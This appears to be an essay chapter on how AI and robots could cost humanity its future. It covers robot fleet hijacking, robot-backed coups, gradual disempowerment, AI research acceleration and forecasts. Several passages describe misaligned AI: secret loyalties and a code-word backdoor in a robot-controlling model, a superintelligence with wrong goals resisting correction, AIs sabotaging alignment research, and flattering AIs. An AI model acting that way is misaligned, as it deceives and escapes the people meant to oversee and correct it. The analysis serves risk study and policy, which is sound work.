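Binder assumes that capable robots already exist. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, and Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI was not close to AGI.

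He does argue that robots would follow soon after AGI. An AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered the skills a robot needs, such as spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also thinks the machinery is good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people with simple hook-shaped artificial hands can farm and weld.

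These examples show that a skilled operator can do a lot with crude hands, but not that cheap robots could do the same work all day for years. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, whereas Binder assumes they work almost continuously. Batteries that workers or other robots could swap in minutes would reduce the time lost to charging.

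Cost is a smaller problem. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes it falls by 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to roughly $10,000.

Binder's results also suggest that mediocre robots could still produce fast growth. A robot that did only a tenth of the expected work would slow growth about as much as one that cost ten times more, and the economy in his model still doubles in 18 months with robots and computing at ten times the price. But if robots cannot do an essential job at all, building more of them would not help. For now, robots that fail at nearly half their household chores still need people to finish the work.

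## How robots could cost humanity its future without a hostile superintelligence

Robots could do great harm even if no AI sought power for itself. Criminals or an enemy state could hijack thousands of them and order them to attack people. A president or the head of a company could use obedient robots to take over a country. People might also lose their influence slowly, without anyone planning it, once governments and companies no longer needed their work. Humanity would probably recover from a mass hijacking, but a dictatorship backed by robots or a slow loss of influence would be harder to reverse.

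Robots can also hurt people by accident. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. They also imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, and a swarm of robots that runs people over while trying to clear a jam. Such accidents could kill many people over the years, but they would happen in separate places, and people could withdraw a model that kept causing them.

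### Hijacked robots

A hijacking could be much worse than an accident because one attacker might control many robots at once. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control. These robots include self-driving cars, drones and household machines as well as humanoids. Makers typically send the same software to every robot of a given model, so an attacker who corrupted an update, or found a flaw they all shared, would not have to break into them one by one. The researchers worry most that AGI could help attackers find such flaws and then direct the robots intelligently.

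RAND sorts the possible harm by who is behind it.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy states | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency using robots | General warfare using robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
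| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

In the most detailed example, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The attack endangers the million people who live or work in the area and disrupts a third of American container shipping. Repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced many skilled repair workers, since nobody would trust the robots any more.

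Researchers have already found serious flaws in commercial humanoids. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports weaknesses that affect the whole fleet of the Chinese maker Unitree, whose humanoids and four-legged robots share much of their software. In August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described two ways for an outsider to take full control of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid, and nobody had verified which software versions fixed them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a new database shows that attackers could exploit most known robot flaws without touching the machine, though the practical risk to most British households is still small.

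These findings show that attackers can hijack individual robots. Taking over a whole fleet at once would be harder, especially if the attacker had to be within wireless range of each robot. But Unitree made about a quarter of the humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, so a flaw in its software could affect much of the world's supply.

Even a very successful hijacking of humanoid robots would probably leave most people alive. Suppose the world has 100 million humanoids and an attacker seizes the 29% built by the largest maker. If each robot killed ten people before someone stopped it, 290 million people would die, or about 3.5% of humanity. That would be several times the death toll of the Second World War, but nearly eight billion people would survive. To kill everyone, each robot would have to kill about 280 people, including those living far from any robot.

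The robots would also run out of power. Most current humanoids work for only two to four hours on a charge, and people could cut the electricity to their charging stations. If the attack wrecked the power grid, the robots would soon stop too. Hijacked robots also couldn't multiply the way a virus does inside its victims, because replacements would have to come from a factory.

This argument becomes weaker as robots multiply. An attacker who controlled a billion humanoids would need each to kill only about eight people to kill everyone. If robots also ran most farms and power stations, hunger could kill more people than violence did. Even so, once the robots broke down, nothing would hunt the survivors or stop them from rebuilding. The loss could be permanent if the robots kept fighting and could recharge, repair and replace themselves without people, but they would then be part of a self-sufficient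 AI population.

Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. Makers should design robots to fail safely, for instance by moving out of the way and stopping when something breaks. Regulators should require safeguards against tampering and hacking. Laws should make companies liable for harm and ban the most dangerous combinations of features, such as weapons on capable civilian robots. Other options include keeping AGI out of robots' control systems and allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station.

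The paper also suggests giving each robot no more ability than its job requires, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. But people want humanoids because one machine can do many jobs, and the paper acknowledges that few, if any, broad restrictions would be free of economic costs. The charging-station rule would stop a stranger from reprogramming a robot in the street, but it wouldn't stop a corrupt employee from putting hostile code into the official update.

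RAND also proposes a secure channel through which authorised people could take control of a robot that has malfunctioned or been hacked. This would help against hijackers but give great power to whoever decides who is authorised.

### Coups without soldiers

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, starts from this fact to explain how a small group could use AI to seize power.

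Any of these groups can bring a coup down. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Many officials refused to work for him, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

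A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed by one of them. Suppose it depends on 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If robots replace most of the officers and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%. Real officers influence one another, so their choices are not independent. But robots running identical software would hardly make separate choices at all, so an order that one obeyed would probably work on the rest.

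Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace generals and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person instead of the law. Developers could build a secret loyalty into military AI, so that an army that seemed to serve the government would obey the head of an AI company during a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons and hack their opponents.

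A small experiment shows how a secret loyalty might work. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in an AI model that controls robots, and that a single code word set off dangerous behaviour. Ordinary tests may miss such a trigger because it does nothing until somebody uses it. Hiding a loyalty in a whole army would be much harder, because the robots would have to recognise the right moment and act together without revealing the plot.

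Software alone could do the work of many officials, spies and propagandists, but coup plotters would also need people or machines to occupy buildings, arrest opponents and face crowds. Armed drones and vehicles could do much of this, so the machines would not have to look human. According to Perlo and colleagues, armies did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat in 2025. A coup might not require a huge robot army, though, because small forces have sometimes taken power while the rest of the army stood aside.

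Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, too. Many have obeyed orders to massacre civilians, and many coups have succeeded. Robots that always refused illegal orders might protect people better. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and that no single person or small group have sole access to the most powerful ones. Governments would need to adopt these rules before robots replaced most soldiers, because a leader who already had a loyal robot army could ignore them.

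A coup in one country, however cruel, would not be an existential catastrophe, because other countries could resist the new regime, take in its refugees and outlast it. It would become one only if such regimes came to control the whole world, used their power badly enough to destroy most of the future's value, and could never be removed. AI might make their rule permanent by enforcing it long after the founders had died.

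Extending power from one country to the whole world looks like the hardest of these steps, but an industrial explosion could make it easier. A country whose production doubled faster than its rivals' would soon far outproduce them, and a small group that had seized power there might then be able to dominate other countries. A robot-backed coup is therefore a more plausible route to existential catastrophe than a hijacking, even though it might kill far fewer people.

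### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. People can steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but much of their influence comes from being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to function without people.

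Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP is paid to workers. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted. Investment could also shift away from people. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that investors would question putting money into human skills that brought lower returns than fully automated production.

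States need people too. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens, can ignore those citizens more easily. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with robots would need its citizens even less than an oil state does, since oil states still rely on human police.

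Culture has had a similar safeguard. Harmful beliefs and customs can spread, but one that ruins every community that adopts it tends to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems created and passed on most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading even while it destroyed the people who believed in it.

Using one of these systems to correct the others could weaken people's influence. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, so the state would have more power over them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues think such pressures could weaken human influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time, without any AI planning it.

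Life might seem to be getting better while this happened. Suppose people direct 95% of the economy and that part grows by 3% a year, while AI directs the other 5%, which grows by 30% a year. After 30 years, the part directed by people will have more than doubled, but it will make up less than 2% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. According to the paper, this could eventually lead to human extinction.

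Poorer countries might lose their influence first. Colonial rule was brutal, but it depended on the labour of the people it exploited. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that AGI could end that dependence, leaving much of the Global South excluded rather than exploited. People whom no powerful country needed as workers, customers or allies would have little to bargain with.

### Whether property, votes or AI advisers would protect people

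People could own the machines that replaced them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could make so many copies that competition would keep those wages very low, and governments could tax them. On this view, people would lose their jobs, but humanity would keep control of the economy.

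But most people own little capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that labour is spread out because nobody can accumulate extra brains, whereas a few people can own most of the machines. The critic agrees that wealth would probably become highly concentrated. Owners also need a state to enforce their property rights, and a state that no longer needed the owners might stop doing so. Property is therefore a good reason to doubt that *everyone* would lose power, but it offers little protection to people who own almost nothing.

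*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers worries about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while AI systems wrote the laws, advised the politicians and carried out their decisions. A government would also risk less by ignoring an election if it did not need the voters' work or taxes and had robots in place of soldiers who could refuse its orders.

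Norway shows that an oil-rich state can stay democratic, probably in part because it was already a democracy when it found its oil. This is some reason to hope strong institutions could survive automation. But Norway still needs its people to teach, build and serve in the army, so its example does not show whether democracy would last in a state that could do without them.

AI advisers might help citizens keep up. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI systems could represent people in lawmaking on matters that people can't handle themselves. The critic thinks people with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were losing power and could act to stop it.

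Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, answers that companies and states would also have AI, and could afford better versions. Today, a clever person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal AI might have little chance against the company's best one. The company's AIs could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would serve people with different goals.

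For illustration, Kulveit supposes that people hold 60% of the world's ability to pursue goals, and companies and states hold 20% each. If AI made people twice as effective but companies and states ten times as effective, the people's share would fall to 23%, even though each person could do more than before. Kulveit still thinks personal AIs would help, but he says people would also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

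Much of the disagreement is about competition. Two rival countries might both prefer to keep people in charge of their armies, but each might hand control to AI for fear that the other would do so first. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to such pressure to outcompete those who resist it. The critic finds it hard to see how this would disempower the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies. They would have excellent advice and strong reasons to cooperate, and they would deal with one another often enough to punish anyone who broke an agreement.

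The critic also describes a world in which gradual disempowerment might happen anyway. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete. The AI they use does not seek power but often pursues worthless goals of its own. People who delegate more to it get ahead of their neighbours, while humanity's total share shrinks. Many people prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and those who object use less AI and gradually lose influence.

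This scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned, which it may not. If the AIs were good enough to help with alignment research, they might correct the remaining faults, and if they sabotaged it, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

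People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be historically unusual. But he warns that the reaction may not be peaceful, and that some of the most serious disruption could come from conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

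Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, and a slow process would give them time. But protests and strikes work best while companies and governments still need people. If most of the opposition came only after robots had taken over the farms, factories and police, it would have much less power. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* predicts that law will be important in protecting human decision-making from competitive pressure, and such laws would be easier to pass while protests and strikes were still effective.

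Gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if people could not realistically regain their influence and the resulting future had lost most of its value. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, citizens who received their income from AI companies would still have influence if they could replace the government and change the companies' goals. The case that every human would permanently lose influence is therefore weaker than the case for a gradual loss, which is quite strong. It is more likely that a small group of owners and officials would keep power, which could be just as bad for everyone else.

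### What robots add to software

An AI without robots could replace accountants, programmers and many civil servants, but people would still grow the food, repair the power lines and carry the guns. Even if office workers had lost all their bargaining power, a strike by lorry drivers and electricians could bring a country to a halt, and soldiers could still refuse to break it up. Capable robots could replace those workers and soldiers too.

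Perlo and colleagues note that human strength and energy limit tasks necessary for survival, such as growing food and building shelter. Whoever owned the robots that did these jobs could therefore control what other people needed to live. The owners could also do without most workers, who would then have little power to bargain by refusing to work.

A robot's human shape probably matters more for labour than for force. Drones and armed vehicles can already fight without legs or fingers, but a humanoid could take over a job in an ordinary kitchen, warehouse or hospital without anyone having to rebuild the workplace. So a country might automate its army long before its care homes, and soldiers might lose the power to block orders by refusing them while other workers could still strike.

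Today's humanoid robots have removed very little of this protection. There are only tens of thousands of them, compared with around 20 million active soldiers and more than three billion workers. Most are used for performances, research and collecting data.

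## How soon the point of no return could come

"Within our lifetimes" means by about 2072 for a person of the world's median age, about 31, and by about 2100 for a child born in 2026. These dates are based on the United Nations' 2024 life tables, in which the 31-year-old can expect to live roughly 46 more years and the newborn about 74. The tables apply today's death rates to people's whole lives, so both will probably live somewhat longer if medicine keeps improving.

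### Three dates

People who ask when AI might destroy humanity's future could mean when superintelligence arrives, when humanity passes the point of no return, or when the loss becomes obvious. These dates could be decades apart.

Suppose a superintelligence arrives in 2035 and runs companies and ministries well. By 2060 it also controls the robots that grow food, police the streets and repair power lines, and people could no longer switch it off if they tried. Its goals are slightly wrong, but keeping people comfortable takes few of its resources. Life stays pleasant until 2110, when the superintelligence starts replacing farmland with power stations.

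The catastrophe would happen in 2060, because that would be the last chance to prevent the loss. Someone who is 31 today would be 65 then and would die around 2072, believing that things had gone well. Even a child born this year would probably die before the loss became visible.

The point of no return could also come before superintelligence, for example if a dictator used fairly ordinary AI and an obedient robot army to make a regime permanent. It might never come if people kept control of a superintelligence. Forecasters mostly predict when some kind of AI will arrive, which is easier to define and check than the point of no return. After that arrival, the time left to prevent a loss would depend largely on how long AI still depends on people.

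### How AI research could speed itself up

Superintelligence could arrive soon after AI takes over AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which can then find still better algorithms. Progress may not accelerate, though, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the matter to whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use r for the number of times quality doubles when effort doubles. Effort means all the work ever put into the problem, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people. A doubling in quality means an improvement as useful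 as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Suppose AIs do all the research, and the amount they do rises in step with the quality of their software. Each doubling in quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
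|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

Nobody knows r well enough to say which row is right. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. One estimate for AI software as a whole is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Another review, which accounts for limited computing power for experiments, puts r between 0.5 and 2. Both ranges include values at which progress would slow down.

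According to a March 2025 estimate, there is about a 50% chance that better software alone would make AI progress accelerate. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots also build the chip factories. These figures don't account for regulation or other efforts to slow AI down. The acceleration would also end eventually, because as software approaches its physical limits, each doubling of research effort would produce less than one doubling of software performance.

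Even a short acceleration could greatly expand the AI workforce. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, though ten years' worth was possible. Each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run. At that rate, three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and each would also be more capable.

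### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this has begun comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

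METR concluded that Anthropic's models had probably been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

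METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check METR's main reasons for thinking that AI is the cause.

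Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

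Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

√(L × C)

where L is the researchers' labour and C is the computing power they can use for experiments. Tripling the rate without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days while one day passes outside. If the acceleration feeds on itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

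A less dramatic possibility is that Anthropic simply benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the LessWrong forum, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and progress across the leading models as a whole has not sped up twice. Epoch AI also dates a general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though it finds none on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

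The public figures fit this explanation about as well as they fit METR's. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and its claim about AI is about why progress is still fast now. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is responsible.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the acceleration makes self-improvement look more plausible whether or not AI caused it. If AI did, it is already contributing a lot of research labour. If it didn't, the same research effort must be producing more progress than expected, which also strengthens the feedback loop. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because experiments might still run short of computing power.

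In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done.

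### OpenAI's pretraining record

A second piece of evidence appeared on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. The loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is 4 if the model has narrowed the next piece of text down to four equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants AI companies to use pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards.

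OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

Part of the contrast comes from how little had changed before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it gained the benefits of two years of ordinary human research all at once and had spare computing power to use. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape may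 come from how OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the later training by reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. The sevenfold figure therefore doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. It does show that pretraining, which had nearly stalled at OpenAI, is improving quickly again, so progress no longer depends so heavily on training by reward.

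### What forecasters now expect

The newest forecasts mostly concern the automation of AI research, and their definitions differ. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder milestone, is an AI so good at research that a company would rather use it without human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Neither milestone requires superintelligence or the ability to do physical work.

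In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who made a similar extrapolation using Anthropic's internal data.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
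|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence, by naive extrapolation | Before November 2027 |
| Pachocki, reported by Lorica | A burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms | Possibly as early as 2027 |

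The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's date follows from an assumption she calls naive, and both her argument and the AI Futures Project's forecast rely on METR's report. If METR is wrong about the cause of the acceleration, both become weaker.

A deliberate slowdown is also possible. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss curve. He wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but listed several drawbacks of using loss as the limit. For example, companies might put more effort into training by reward, which has alignment problems of its own.

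Sceptics seldom offer a different date. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, so they have no reason to predict when it will arrive. Many economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, but that is a separate question from when superintelligence will arrive. Lee's median estimate for AI that no longer needs people is about 50 years away, which is compatible with every date in the table.

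### How forecasts have moved

Older forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at about 2060. But when asked about the full automation of every *occupation*, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance only by 2116. A typical person alive today can expect to live until 2047, but even a newborn would probably die before 2116.

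At the end of 2024, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 50% chance of general AI by about 2031. The definition required the system to be able to assemble a complicated model car, so poor robot dexterity could delay the milestone until long after AI had become better at math than every mathematician.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the same advance would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

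The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the group's timelines as slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's November report, the group calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario.

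The laboratories' older statements now look less bold. In October 2025, OpenAI's leaders discussed automating AI research by 2028. Palazzolo's *How Realistic is OpenAI’s 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* questioned that target. OpenAI also wrote that its systems seemed closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. Outside experts can also be too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

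A forecast that shifts by a year or more within months should carry a wide margin of error in both directions. The next revision may also be harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Two timelines

Even if superintelligence arrives soon, the point of no return may come anywhere from a few months to several decades later. Two hypothetical timelines show how much this delay depends on robots. Both assume that a superintelligence with the wrong goals arrives in 2030, a few years after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. They differ only in how long it takes to automate physical work.

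In the fast timeline, the world has 3 million robots by the end of 2030 that can do almost any manual job. Their number doubles every year and reaches about 100 million by the end of 2035. Chip factories and mines take a few years longer to automate, and AI becomes self-sufficient in 2038. Building 3 million such robots by 2030 would require a breakthrough in software and rapid growth in production.

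In the slow timeline, superintelligence transforms science, software and office work, but robots keep wearing out and failing at essential repairs. AI depends on millions of human workers until 2076, fifty years from now.

| | Fast timeline | Slow timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI no longer needs people | 2038 | 2076 |
| Age then of a person who is 31 today | 43 | 81, four years past their life expectancy |
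| Age then of a child born in 2026 | 12 | 50 |
| Latest point of no return if the AI turns hostile | About 2038 | About 2076 |

In the fast timeline, nearly everyone now alive would face the danger, since about nine in ten would still be living in 2038 at today's death rate. People would have at most eight years between the arrival of superintelligence and the loss of their last physical advantage. Most of the work to make AI safe would have to happen before 2030, because an AI with the wrong goals might resist correction after that.

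In the slow timeline, the typical person alive today would probably die before AI could do without human workers. People younger than about 27, somewhat under half of the world's population, could expect to live until then. People would have decades to discover bad goals in AI systems, practise living without AI and write better laws. But a newborn would be middle-aged by then, so even a fifty-year delay would not put the danger beyond the lifetimes of everyone alive today.

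But 2076 is only the latest date for the point of no return. An AI or a dictator could take control much earlier, while AI still needed human workers. The slow timeline would therefore protect people alive now much better from extinction than from permanent disempowerment.

The two timelines match a wider division among people who expect advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours, one camp expects an explosion in AI abilities over 3 to 12 months and worries most about a sudden loss of control or concentration of power. The other expects change to build up over 5 to 20 years and worries more about gradual disempowerment. Both camps expect physical changes to happen faster than in the slow timeline.

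Tests of AI models alone could not distinguish the two timelines, because AI's intellectual progress is the same in both. A better measure would be the number of people needed to run and repair the factories that make chips and robots, for a given amount of output. If a factory needs 1,000 people now, that number must halve about ten times to reach one. It would halve about every 14 months in the fast timeline and every five years in the slow one, so by the end of 2029 the factory would need about 180 people in the fast timeline and 660 in the slow one.

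Governments could start collecting these figures now. They would have to count outside repair crews and parts suppliers too, since a company can make a factory look automated by moving its workers elsewhere. Even if the number fell rapidly at first, full automation could still be far off, because the last few jobs may be the hardest to automate. But if the number had barely fallen by 2030, AI would be very unlikely to manage without people by 2038.

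## How likely people think it is, and what the numbers are worth

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future range from well under 1% to more than 99%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what AI will do, and partly because they are estimating different events. Some people count only human extinction, while others include a takeover that leaves people alive or a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's population.

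### Surveys

The most familiar figures come from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In one question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, for example, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

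For another question, researchers had to assume that AI able to outperform humans on all tasks would exist one day. On that assumption, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that the result would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That wording could also include other disasters, such as a permanent tyranny.

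These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

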